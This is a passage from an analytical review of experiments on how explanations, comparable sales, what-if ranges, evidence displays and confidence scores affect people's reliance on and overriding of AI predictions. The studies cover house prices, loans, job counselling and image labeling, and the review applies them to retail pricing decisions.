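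This measures agreement with the model. The model explained 72% of the variation in prices it had not seen, so some of the movement was probably towards the truth. The regression does not test that. The experts also entered their beliefs in the same format as the drivers, so some may have repeated numbers they remembered.

### Drivers that agree and drivers that contradict

Bauer and colleagues counted a driver as confirming if it had the same sign as the expert's earlier belief, which happened about half the time, and as conflicting otherwise. Confirming drivers received a weight of 0.47 in the expert's later belief, and conflicting drivers 0.30. The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it supports what one already thinks.

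The pattern was clearest for beliefs that experts had rated at least 4 out of 5 for confidence. For these, a conflicting driver had a weight of 0.15, against 0.45 for a confirming one. For less confident beliefs, the weights were 0.34 and 0.45, and the difference was not significant. However, the contrast between the two groups of beliefs is uncertain. The extra weight for confirmation was 0.30 for confident beliefs and 0.11 for less confident ones, a gap of only about 1.6 standard errors based on the reported figures.

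It is also not clear that the experts were irrational. Bauer and colleagues argue that someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, would give a driver the same weight whether or not it matched what they already believed. That holds if the person already knows how reliable the model is. The experts received no feedback on its reliability, and an experienced valuer who sees a driver with a sign that looks wrong has some reason to suspect the model. Resisting such a driver is an error only if the valuer is mistaken, and the experiment didn't measure how often that happened.

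### An apartment in Chemnitz

The model had not been trained on any apartments in Chemnitz, where prices depend on different factors than in Frankfurt and Cologne. Property professionals in Germany generally know how much the eastern and western markets differ, but experts who had seen price drivers for the two western cities still priced the Chemnitz apartment differently. The table shows average estimates in euros per square metre.

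| Green vote in the district | No aid | Prediction only | Prediction and drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,752 | 5,141 | 3,140 |
| High | 5,231 | 4,600 | 6,092 |

In the western cities, the SHAP values were about −€613 for a low Green vote and +€652 for a high one, a gap of €1,265. In Chemnitz, the experts who had seen these values put the gap at €2,952, more than twice as much. Most of the effect came from the experts whose beliefs about Green voters had changed the most.

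With so few experts, each average in the table is based on a few dozen estimates at most, and the differences for the high Green vote were significant only at *p* < 0.1. The drivers changed the experts' prices by about 20% on average, but the three groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy when Bauer and colleagues compared their estimates with actual Chemnitz prices.

The same effect could occur at a retailer if analysts learned from the price drivers shown for city shops that a warm week supports higher prices, then applied that to shops in mountain resorts, where the software makes no recommendations. This would not appear in the override log.

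### Counting the same reason twice

Before the experts' experiment, Bauer and colleagues ran one with 607 lay participants that let them measure whether showing drivers led to better decisions. Each participant had ten money units and decided whether to invest them with a borrower. The investor ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing if the borrower kept the money. The borrowers were real people who had made their choice in an earlier study. Participants saw ten facts about each borrower, such as how patient or competitive the person was.

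Participants made ten decisions alone, twenty with a model's prediction, and then ten more alone. For 301 participants, the prediction came with LIME drivers. The article's supplement, *Explainable AI and Information Processing*, describes these as green and red bars whose length showed how strongly each trait counted for or against repayment. The model was right about 70% of the time. The table gives the share of decisions that earned the participant the most money.

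| | Alone, before | With the model | Alone, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and drivers | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The two groups performed similarly at first. The group shown the price drivers then did significantly worse, both when using the model (*p* < 0.01) and afterwards without it (*p* < 0.02).

Most of the damage came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers, whose competitiveness appeared as a long red bar. When the model predicted that such a borrower would repay, people who saw the bars overrode it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only the prediction. The most competitive borrowers had repaid about as often as the others (77.4% against 79.8%). The model predicted repayment even with a penalty for competitiveness, so participants who refused because of the red bar were probably counting it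 twice.

The same mistake is easy to make with prices. Suppose the software recommends $44 for a coat and lists high stock as a driver worth −$6. An analyst who then cuts the price to $40 because stock is high counts the stock twice, since the $44 already includes the $6 reduction.

In this experiment, showing the drivers made participants worse at telling borrowers who would repay from those who would not. Since nearly 80% of borrowers repaid, the published figures imply that both groups turned away about 57% of the borrowers who would not have repaid. But the group shown the drivers invested with only 57.5% of those who would have repaid, compared with 64.6% in the other group.

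Someone who invested every time in the game would have been right nearly 80% of the time, more often than the model. A display that made people warier was therefore likely to make them less accurate, though the drop might have been smaller with less reliable borrowers.

Participants kept what they learned from the drivers when it matched their existing beliefs, but not when it contradicted them. At first they gave the most weight to whether a borrower was agreeable, which the drivers indicated hardly mattered. They cut that weight by 45% while the drivers were on the screen, then restored it once the drivers were gone. They had also distrusted competitive borrowers from the start, and the drivers supported that view. Participants gave competitiveness more weight as a result, and continued to do so after the drivers were removed.

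### Which reasons staff use for an override

An analyst who sees price drivers may override different prices, and for different reasons. This improves discrimination between right and wrong recommendations only if the new reasons are better at picking out the wrong ones. In Study 1 discrimination got worse, and the study of experts didn't test it. In the earlier experiments with a visible formula, people also became worse at correcting the model's errors, but they seem to have missed a problem, whereas the investors in Study 1 gave one piece of information too much weight.

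Drivers may also fail to correct the beliefs that most need correcting. Suppose one analyst is sure that a cheaper rival forces a jacket's price down, and another is sure that shoppers take the rival's lower price as a sign of poor quality, so the jacket can cost more. Both see a driver that takes $3 off the recommended price because the rival is cheaper. Based on the estimates from the German experts, the first analyst would become more convinced and the second would hardly change, so their overrides may grow further apart. Bauer and colleagues therefore advise companies to compare staff beliefs with how the model works before introducing explanations, and to discuss openly any explanations that contradict those beliefs. Companies could collect the beliefs with the sliders from the first stage of the experiment.

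Other work by overlapping teams complicates this. *Please take over* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) found that estate agents delegated more valuations to the model when it came with explanations. Agents who knew the market well were generally more willing to do so, while those who knew little did so only if the explanation matched their own ideas. *Knowing (not) to know* (von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025) found that people delegated more often and more effectively when explanations showed that the model's logic differed from theirs, because this lowered their confidence. So a driver that contradicts a person's view of the market can be useful even if that view stays the same, but it can also lower the confidence of people who were doing well.

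### Job counsellors and matching reasons

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović tested the display of drivers in a workplace. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors at a European public employment agency saw an algorithm's assessment of each new client's risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high. They could keep or override it, and then rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. Counsellors at three job centres also saw the six inputs that had contributed most to the assessment, according to SHAP, while those at three others did not.

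The researchers worked out from the counsellors' final assessments which inputs mattered most to them, such as age or a social integration subsidy, and counted how many of these appeared among the six drivers. Showing the drivers raised confidence by 0.28 points more when at least four matched than when none did. The difference was only 0.03 points compared with clients who had up to two matches.

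Wan and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias. In their regression, confidence at the centres that showed drivers was 0.25 points lower with no matches and only 0.03 higher with four or more, which together make up the 0.28. Most of the effect was a loss of confidence when the reasons didn't match, which agrees with what von Zahn and colleagues found. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024), which also studied employment counsellors, argues that explanations can draw attention to an input that conflicts with a person's beliefs and away from other relevant ones.

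The results for overrides are more worrying. The researchers identified inputs that tended to lead counsellors to raise a client's risk above the algorithm's figure. When counsellors did raise it, their confidence was about 0.18 points higher at centres that showed drivers than at those that didn't if the drivers included at least two of these inputs, and 0.09 points lower if they included none. The algorithm's reasons apparently made counsellors surer about overriding it. The effect was smaller for overrides that lowered the risk.

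The experiment didn't measure whether the assessments were right, so it can't show whether the extra confidence was justified. It also compared only six job centres, but the significance tests treated each assessment as a separate observation. If the centres differed in other ways, those tests overstate how certain the results are.

### Wrong reasons for the right answer

A recommended price can be right even when its drivers are misleading, for instance because some of one input's effect has been credited to a duplicate. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) tested what people learn in a comparable situation. They asked 160 lay participants to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, first six alone, then twelve with or without help, then six more alone. Those with help always received the correct style. It came with no explanation, a correct one or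 an incorrect one, which might describe the features of a different style. The explanations were short texts written by a language model, not drivers.

With advice, people who saw correct explanations classified 92.5% of the buildings correctly, compared with 86.0% for people who saw wrong explanations (*p* = 0.021). Since the advice was always right, every error was a harmful override, and people who saw wrong explanations made nearly twice as many. The group without an explanation classified 87.9% correctly, which was not significantly different from the group with wrong explanations.

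When people worked alone again, those who had seen correct explanations scored 72.5% and those who had seen wrong ones scored 63.3%, a marginally significant difference (one-sided *p* = 0.085). People who had seen wrong explanations still did better than those who had never had any help (51.3%). A language model also graded written answers about the three styles. On these, people who had seen wrong explanations scored lower than those who had seen advice without explanations (54.6% against 62.4%, *p* = 0.046).

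Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations leave people with flawed knowledge. Their evidence is stronger for what participants could say about architectural styles than for how well they classified buildings. The participants were also beginners with few firm beliefs about architecture. The German experts resisted price drivers mainly where they were already confident, so a misleading driver would probably do most harm to an analyst who is new to a product line.

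## Comparable sales and what-if explanations in house-price experiments

Property valuers were justifying prices long before anyone calculated price drivers. They take the sale price of a comparable house and adjust it for its differences from the house they are valuing, which they call the subject.

Suppose a comparable sold for $500,000, and the subject is 500 square feet larger but three miles farther from downtown. If an extra 1,000 square feet adds $20,000 and each extra mile takes off $5,000, the adjusted price is

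$500,000 + 0.5 × $20,000 − 3 × $5,000 = $495,000

(The figures come from *Comparables XAI*, which gives $505,000 because of a sign error.) The valuer repeats this with a few more sales and averages the results, often giving more weight to the most similar houses.

The rates per square foot and per mile are the weak part of the method. They normally come from market data or the valuer's own knowledge. Of five property professionals the researchers interviewed, one admitted using rates without deriving them, and another said companies calculate them differently.

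### Adjustments taken from the price model

The researchers, at the National University of Singapore, designed a display that looks like a valuer's table but takes its adjustments from the price model. A flat rate per square foot is inaccurate when two houses are very different, because the same extra space adds more value to some houses than to others. Their software therefore moves from the comparable house to the one being valued in a series of steps, which they call a trace. Each step changes as few attributes as possible, and the software calculates its effect from the model's prices.

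The tutorial for participants used a 910-square-foot house near downtown. The table shows the trace from one comparable to that house.

| Step | Change | Effect on price | Price so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sale | – | – | $600,000 |
| 1 | Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| 2 | Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $526,000 |
| 3 | Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,800 |

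Anyone who reads the last row has a reason to question the model, which adds $44,800 for being about 260 feet closer to downtown.

A second comparable, which sold for $710,000, comes to $662,300 after adjustments. Weighting the two by similarity gives an estimate of about $620,200. The same screen shows that the model priced the subject house at $504,600, and that it priced the first comparable 7.6% too low and the second 11.3% too low.

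### What an adjusted sale can reveal

If the steps follow the model exactly, they add up to the difference between the model's prices for the two houses. Then

adjusted price = sale price + (model's price for the subject − model's price for the comparable)

The sale price is the only figure in this sum that does not come from the model. Rearranging gives

adjusted price = model's price for the subject + (sale price − model's price for the comparable)

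An adjusted comparable is the model's price for the subject plus the model's error on one similar house. In the tutorial, exact steps would have given $550,200 and $584,600. The trace only approximates the model because the researchers wanted the steps to be few and simple. The steps in the table add up to −$29,200, but the model prices the two houses $49,800 apart.

This correction helps when the model makes the same mistake on both houses, for instance by undervaluing a whole district. (If the comparable was in the model's training data, the correction will probably be too small, since models usually fit those cases better than new ones.) It doesn't help when the model misprices a feature that differs between the houses. For example, the formula overpriced the three-bathroom New York apartment at $1.5 million. If a one-bathroom apartment of the same size had sold for $800,000, the model's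 adjustment would add $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and bring the price back to $1.5 million. Three or four such sales would all be adjusted to about that figure, so real sales would appear to support the error. The unadjusted $800,000 would be a much better sign that the formula's price was too high.

One participant in *Comparables XAI* said that the small differences between the adjusted prices gave them more confidence, but the prices agree partly because the same model adjusted them all. The professionals disagreed about the imaginary houses along the trace. One, who often struggles to find enough comparables, thought they could serve as additional references. Another objected that they have no market prices. The objection is stronger, because the prices of the imaginary houses come from the model that the valuer is trying to check. A valuer could check the model against rates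 derived from separate market data instead.

### Whether people caught the model's mistakes

In a first study, 25 university students thought aloud while they estimated house prices, salaries or energy use. One raised an estimate above the model's because the model had underestimated all the comparables, in effect applying the correction above by eye. Another saw errors in both directions and could infer little from them. A third checked only whether each adjustment went in a sensible direction, then accepted the estimate on the screen. A fourth stopped opening the steps once a few practice cases had convinced him.

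The main experiment had 330 online participants, who estimated either house prices or salaries. Everyone saw one to four comparables with their actual values, the model's estimate for each and its error. The researchers divided participants into four groups, which saw the comparables with

- an average weighted by similarity;
- a linear formula fitted to those few comparables;
- a linear adjustment for each attribute;
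- the trace.

For each case, participants gave a 90% confidence range for the actual value, and the midpoint counted as their estimate. Participants with the trace had smaller errors than the other groups (*p* < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (*p* = 0.0008). The other three groups performed about equally well, so linear adjustments, the closest to a valuer's usual method, were no better than unadjusted comparables. Adding a second comparable reduced errors, but participants did worse with four than with three (*p* = 0.0014).

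Participants saw wrong estimates, since the house-price model was off by $107,800 on average, and the tutorial warned them that the tool could be wrong. But the researchers did not measure whether anyone caught the errors. They averaged the results over all cases, whether the model was close or far off, and did not ask participants for an estimate before the display appeared. When they compared the four methods without users, the trace also produced the most accurate estimates, so someone who copied the number on the screen would have done better with the trace without detecting any errors.

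The experiment also had no group that saw the model's price without comparables, so it doesn't show how much the comparables contributed. Narrower ranges are better only if they still contain the actual value about 90% of the time, and the main measures don't directly show whether they did.

### Choosing which sales to show

The researchers supplied the comparables and acknowledge that choosing them is difficult in practice. The choice can determine whether a recommended price looks right, even when every sale shown is genuine. Suppose ten similar apartments sold for between $400,000 and $500,000, and the software recommends $490,000. That price would look right beside the three highest sales and far too high beside the three lowest.

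This can happen unintentionally, because software that looks for houses with a similar *predicted* price will tend to find sales that fit the prediction. An analyst who has already decided on an override can also search until they find enough sales to support it. Some of the students considered only the one or two closest comparables, so the order of the list may also matter.

A company can reduce the problem by setting a rule in advance for choosing comparables and leaving prices out of that rule. The similarity measure in *Comparables XAI* used only attributes such as size, age and distance to downtown. The screen could also show how many sales qualified and the full spread of their prices. Neither step helps with attributes missing from the data. The tutorial told participants that the neighborhood might affect the price but was not among the listed attributes. Two houses with a high similarity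 score could therefore be in very different areas.

Recorded sales also leave out the houses that didn't sell. If an owner asked $520,000 and found no buyer, the comparables omit that evidence about the market. A retailer has the same problem if it compares a coat only with coats that customers bought, so its comparables should include the coats left unsold at each price. Rivals' asking prices, such as those on a map of competing holiday rentals, are even weaker evidence, because perhaps nobody paid them.

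### What-if cases and what-if ranges

What-if explanations, which researchers call counterfactual explanations, describe a change in the inputs that would change the model's output. An analyst who knows that an input is wrong, such as a stock count, can use them to find out what the model would recommend with the right one, which the drivers of a recommendation do not show.

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of a model's house prices on 236 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The houses came from a synthetic dataset modeled on the Dutch housing market, and a random forest priced them from ten characteristics. Participants saw the model's price with no explanation, with SHAP scores for how much each characteristic contributed to the price, with a single what-if case, or with what-if ranges.

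A single-case explanation might be that the model's price would be €50,000 lower if the house had 95 square metres of living space instead of 120. A range explanation might be that the price would be at least €50,000 lower with anything from 80 to 95 square metres. This is a range of inputs, not a range of uncertainty around a forecast. The method looks for a region of inputs in which the model's price stays below the threshold, so a range covers more of the model's behavior than a single case.

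Participants first estimated the actual prices of 20 houses while seeing the model's price and any explanation, and learned the true price after each. Those shown ranges made smaller errors than those shown no explanation, by about 0.16 standard deviations on the transformed scale the researchers used (*p* < 0.05). The improvements for single cases (*p* = 0.079) and driver scores (*p* = 0.163) were not significant. Röber and colleagues describe ranges as clearly superior to the other explanations, but they also report no significant differences between the explanation types, so their evidence favors ranges only over no explanation.

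It is also unclear why they helped. A what-if range contains nothing about the housing market that isn't already in the model. People may have used it to spot prices that depended on an implausible effect. This could work for the New York apartment, because a person who learns that the model would take off $700,000 for two fewer bathrooms might well object. Or people may have stayed closer to the model, which was usually more accurate than they were. For these 20 houses, the researchers report how far people's estimates were from the true price but not how far they were from the model's price.

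In the next 20 cases, participants guessed both the true price and the model's price before seeing the model's price or the explanation. The groups did not differ significantly on either guess, so there was no sign that the what-if ranges had taught people to predict the model.

### Whether the extra reliance was earned

For the last 30 houses, participants chose whether to estimate the price themselves or leave it to the model. Each participant started with 100 points and lost more for larger errors, and a higher score gave a better chance of winning a £50 gift card. When all ten characteristics were visible, people who had seen what-if ranges chose the model significantly more often than people who had seen no explanation (*p* < 0.01). Driver scores and single cases had no significant effect.

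In every group, errors tended to be larger on the houses participants priced themselves than on those they left to the model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people chose which houses to keep, but it suggests that most of them would have done better by delegating more.

This does not show that participants knew when to delegate. They had to choose before seeing the model's price, so they could not reject a particular price that looked wrong. All four groups had also seen the true price of 40 houses, so they had much the same record by which to judge the model. The ranges seem to have made people more willing to hand over a decision, which was profitable because the model was good enough. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the trust was warranted, because they did not vary the model's accuracy. A direct test would give some participants a much worse model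 with the same kind of ranges. If they delegated just as often, the display would be raising acceptance regardless of the model's quality.

In half of these last cases, the researchers hid three of the ten characteristics from the participants. All the groups then chose the model most of the time, with no significant difference between them, which is reasonable when they knew less about the house. But a pricing analyst often has a fact that the model lacks, and the experiment doesn't cover that situation.

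### Evidence for every price band

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts measures against overreliance into two main kinds, those that get people to consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the AI system. What-if ranges are meant to explain the system. Evaluative AI, which the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023, is meant to get people to consider the evidence by showing them evidence for and against each option and leaving the choice to them. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual "recommend and defend" approach, in which the software gives one answer and explains why it is correct.

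Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on house prices in Ames, Iowa. Participants judged whether a house belonged in the low, medium or high price band, based on six facts such as its age, location and construction quality. For each fact and each band, the software calculated a weight of evidence:

weight = ln [share of houses in this band with this fact ÷ share of houses in the other bands with it]

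If 60% of low-priced houses and 20% of other houses have a poor kitchen, a poor kitchen has a weight of ln 3, or about 1.1, in favor of "low". A negative weight counts against a price band. The weights for a band add up to the model's overall support for it if facts are independent within each band and all bands are equally common.

In the main experiment, 302 online participants each judged 12 houses. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's recommended band and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence but not the band it referred to. The third saw the evidence for all three bands and no recommendation. The table shows how often people's choices matched the model's, including in the two groups that never saw its choice. The last two columns give sensitivity and threshold, calculated from these averages.

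| | Chose the model's band when it was wrong | Chose another band when the model was right | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.28 | −0.78 |
| Evidence for a hidden recommendation | 54.2% | 41.2% | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Evidence for every band | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.61 | −0.39 |

Showing evidence for every band made people less likely to accept the model's wrong recommendations, though they also rejected a few more correct ones. Unlike the displays in the earlier house-price experiments, it also appears to have improved people's ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. This comparison is rough because the formulas are for yes-or-no decisions and these people had three options, so someone who avoided the model's wrong band could still have chosen the other wrong one. Hiding the recommendation without showing evidence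 for the alternatives worked worst. People couldn't tell what the evidence referred to and often ignored it.

At these rates, the analyst with 100 recommended prices in the earlier example would lose about $8,800 with the recommendation and $7,300 with evidence for every option. That example assumes that accepting a wrong price costs five times as much as rejecting a right one. If both mistakes cost $100, the analyst would lose slightly less with the recommendation, about $2,900 against $3,000.

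Participants also divided 100 points among the bands to show how likely each was. Le and colleagues graded these answers with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. People who saw evidence for every band scored 0.267, compared with 0.290 for those who saw the recommendation (*p* = 0.016) and 0.295 for those who saw evidence for a hidden recommendation (*p* = 0.003). But by the researchers' formula, someone who always put 50 points on their preferred band would have scored 0.25, so none of the groups did well. Each group took about 18 minutes.

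In a second experiment, 95 new participants did the same task and explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence for every band referred to it more often than the other groups on 10 of the 12 houses. This made them vulnerable when the evidence was wrong. For one house, every fact favored "medium" and there was strong evidence against "high". Everyone who saw this evidence chose "medium", but the house was in the high band.

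The display presented three options, but the evidence for all of them came from one model. A version for retailers could instead show how many units of similar items the retailer had sold at each candidate price. Those sales would be independent of the demand model, at least if the same software had not set the earlier prices and chosen the items to compare. Neither the Ames experiments nor the comparables studies tested such a display.

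Showing evidence for every price band helped participants notice when no band had clearly more support than the others. For one house, "low" and "medium" had similar support, and several participants wrote that either could be right. To see this, they had to compare the weights for six facts across the bands, which a confidence display would have made unnecessary.

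## Confidence scores, ranges and prediction sets

A confidence display is most useful for overrides when its figures point to the wrong prices and the analyst can improve on those prices.

### Thirty doubtful prices

Suppose the software recommends 100 prices and gives 70 of them a confidence score of 95% and the other 30 a score of 60%. If the scores are calibrated, about 3.5 of the 70 and 12 of the 30 will be wrong. An analyst who can check only 30 prices would cover about 12 of the 15.5 expected errors by checking the low-confidence ones, but fewer than five on average by picking 30 at random.

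The marks help even an analyst who has no time to check anything. With the costs used earlier, $500 for accepting a wrong price and $100 for rejecting a right one, it pays to accept a price only if its chance of being right is above 83%. Accepting all 100 prices would cost $7,750 on average. Accepting the 70 and rejecting the 30 unread would cost

3.5 × $500 + 18 × $100 = $3,550

An analyst who could tell exactly which of the 30 were wrong would bring the cost down to $1,750.

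These savings disappear if the marks are badly calibrated. Suppose the prices marked 95% are right only 80% of the time. The 70 then contain 14 errors, the total rises to 26, and checking the 30 doubtful prices covers fewer than half of them. Those 30 are still the best place to start, because 40% of them are wrong. But 80% is below the 83% cutoff, so the analyst should check the other 70 too, which the 95% mark discourages. If the marks are unrelated to the errors, checking the doubtful prices is no better than checking at random.

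The figure of $3,550 also assumes that the analyst can replace a wrong price with a good one. If the analyst sets new prices for all 30 items and, like the model, is right 60% of the time, 12 of the new prices will be wrong, and the company will have paid for the checking without reducing its errors. This could easily happen with items that have little sales history, which are hard for both the model and the analyst to price.

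Marks calibrated on past sales can still fail when the model lacks an input. Suppose a rival shop closes on Monday, and 10 of the 70 prices marked 95% are now too low. If 95% of the other 60 are right, the 70 contain 13 errors, more than the 12 among the doubtful prices. An analyst who relies on the marks will then give less attention to the items where knowing about the closure would help most. An analyst who knows about it should look first at the items the rival also sold, whatever their marks. The company's calibration check won't reveal the problem until it includes sales from after the closure.

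### Income predictions and a score out of ten

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether people use confidence scores well. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. The workers practised on 20 people and then judged 40 more. Each time they gave their own answer first and then chose between it and the model's, gaining five cents if the final answer was right and losing two if it was wrong.

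The researchers drew the cases evenly from five levels of model confidence between 50% and 100%. The model was right on 75% of them, and participants working alone were right on 65%. Half the participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were calibrated.

Participants who saw the confidence figure chose the model's answer more often (*p* = 0.035), and the increase came from cases where the figure was above 80%. Participants who didn't see it relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. The same pattern appeared when people had to decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its answer, which is roughly the position of a manager who lets high-confidence prices go out automatically.

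Yet the final answers were not significantly more accurate. People rarely disagreed with the model when its confidence was high, so there was little to gain from following it more. Participants were also less accurate on average than the model at all five confidence levels, so relying on their own answers when its confidence was low would not have helped. Someone with no other way to judge a case would have done best to ignore the score and always take the model's answer.

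Zhang, Liao and Bellamy also tested what happens when people have information that the model lacks. Half the participants worked with a model that did not use marital status, the most important of the eight facts, and the researchers told them so. This made no significant difference to how often people relied on the model. But the model without marital status was almost as accurate on new data as the full one (83% against 84%), so the extra fact added little. In pricing, a fact missing from the model, such as a rival's closure, could matter far more.

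The experiment had only nine people in each combination of conditions, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. An even smaller follow-up showed nine new participants SHAP drivers instead of a confidence figure, with orange bars for factors that pointed to a high income and blue bars for those that pointed against it. The researchers had hoped that bars of nearly equal length would alert people to a doubtful case. The bars had no visible effect on when people chose the model's answer, whereas the confidence figure did.

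### Explanations added to a confidence score

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger comparison. They recruited 1,626 online workers and kept about 100 for each version of each task. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose the items so that the model was about as accurate as people, scoring 84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions.

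Every participant who had a model's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. The highlights marked the words that supported the model's answer, or those that supported each of the two answers. An adaptive version explained only the model's answer when confidence was high, and also explained the second most likely answer when confidence was low.

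With the confidence score but no explanation, people judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the model and 82% for people without a model. They also did better than both on the other two tasks. Highlighting the words behind the model's answer gave 88% on beer reviews, which was not a significant difference (*p* = 0.24). None of the explanations was significantly better than the confidence score on any task.

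The overall figures combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong. Explaining only the model's answer tended to make people more accurate when the answer was right, but it made them less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when the answer was wrong. The researchers conclude that the explanations raised acceptance whether or not the advice was correct, as display A did in the earlier example.

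Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were easy to spot, and that participants relied on the model less after seeing them, since they learned the right answer after each review. Pricing analysts seldom get such feedback.

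Participants still liked the explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those shown the best adaptive explanations, written by one of the researchers, found the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those shown only the confidence score. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

The beer and book reviews provide a real counterpart to the 70 and 30 prices. The researchers split each set of 50 at the median confidence, about 89%. The 25 reviews with lower confidence contained seven of the model's eight errors, but the model was right on the other 18, so routinely disagreeing with it there would have done more harm than good. The adaptive explanations made people agree less with the model on these reviews, but the final accuracy stayed the same.

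Bansal and colleagues found that explanations added little to a confidence score, but they could not measure the effect of the score itself because no group saw the model's answer without it. People working with the model may have outperformed the model alone mainly because of the tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, people and the model often had difficulty with different cases, whereas in the income experiment they tended to have difficulty with the same ones.

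### Percentages, frequencies and a missed cancer

In both experiments people saw calibrated scores, but the format differed. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, compared formats directly by showing 50 lay participants 15 photographs of skin lesions, three of them melanomas. Participants judged each lesion, saw the model's verdict and could then change their answer. One group saw no confidence figure. The others saw the model's raw percentage, a calibrated percentage, or the calibrated figure as a frequency. For a calibrated confidence of 72%, the frequency group read that the model would call 72 of 100 similar samples benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

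People who saw frequencies switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was higher (*p* < 0.001), but percentages, raw or calibrated, had no detectable effect on when people switched. This fits the income experiment, where people also saw frequencies and followed them. But each group in this experiment had only a dozen or so people, so the result is weak evidence for choosing one format over another. The message also contained two numbers, and some people may have read 51 as the model's confidence, which would have made the model look less certain.

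Frequencies also helped when a person and the model made the same mistake. After learning that the model agreed with them, people who saw no confidence figure became 13 points more confident on a scale of 0 to 100, while people who saw frequencies became slightly less confident.

None of the formats protected people from wrong advice. Among those who at first disagreed with a wrong verdict, between 44% and 61% switched to it, with no significant difference between formats. Cao and colleagues' counts show that, across all four groups, people switched to wrong advice just as often as to right advice, 53% of the time. Their final accuracy was 67%, better than the 53% they achieved alone but well below the model's 80%.

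Much of this comes from one lesion, a melanoma that the model classified as benign with a raw confidence of 94%. This lesion accounts for half of the occasions on which someone needed to resist wrong advice. Before seeing the model's verdict, 86% of participants had correctly called it cancer, and any of them who followed the confidence score would have given up a correct diagnosis. Calibration could not prevent this, even though the calibrated scores averaged 80% across the 15 lesions, matching the model's accuracy.

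### Doubt in the wrong places

Miscalibration can be much worse than this. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied AI systems that pick puzzle pieces from a person's description. The raw probabilities attached to the moves averaged 97%, but only 53% of the moves were right. Asking a model separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one gave figures much closer to the truth. Even so, a right move got a higher score than a wrong one only about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

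The researchers then asked 210 people, divided into five groups, to judge recorded moves. Only one group could see the board. Of the other four, one saw only the AI's original messages. It accepted 78% of the wrong moves, and its sensitivity, or ability to tell right moves from wrong ones, was near zero. Another saw a precise description of the chosen piece, plus an expression of doubt on moves the researchers knew to be wrong. It accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones, a sensitivity of about 1.0.

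In another version, the researchers attached the same expression of doubt to the moves that were most uncertain by the model's own figures, which were only slightly better than chance at identifying errors. People deferred to the doubt but did not make better decisions, and the researchers conclude that such signals can do more harm than good. Participants judged recordings, so they could not ask the AI a question or try again.

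The red warning in the apartment experiments also worked because the researchers knew in advance which prices were wrong. Warnings that a retailer builds from its model's own confidence are closer to the version that failed.

Overstated confidence can sometimes help. Cao and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave better final answers when shown deliberately exaggerated confidence than when shown calibrated confidence. This could happen if people give good advice too little weight and the exaggeration offsets their caution. But exaggeration would lead an analyst who accepts prices with confidence above 83% to accept some whose true chance of being right is lower, and it would increase losses among staff who already accept too many recommendations.

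People can also correct for a bad score if they see how often the advice is right. Poelitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which observed accuracy affected acceptance more than stated confidence did. An analyst who never learns what would have happened at another price has little chance to make that correction.

### Several answers instead of one

A *prediction set* shows uncertainty by listing several possible answers. *Conformal prediction* is a method for deciding how many to list. It uses past cases with known answers that the model did not train on. For each case, the software adds up the probabilities of the model's answers, from most to least likely, until it reaches the right one. It then finds the total that would have been high enough to include the right answer in, say, 95% of these cases. For each new case, it lists answers in the same order until their probabilities reach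 that total, so less clear cases get longer lists.

A conformal prediction set with a 95% target is a list of possible answers that contains the right one at least 95% of the time on average, even if the model's own probabilities are poor. This guarantee holds only if new cases are like the past ones. The 95% is also an average over all cases, so the rate could be 98% for ordinary items and 70% for unusual ones.

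Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested prediction sets with 600 online participants, who each labeled 16 images from 1,000 categories. Participants saw no prediction, the model's best guess with its probability, its ten best guesses with their probabilities, or a prediction set without probabilities. Twelve of the 16 images had heavy distortions, such as blur or frost, that were absent from the model's training data.

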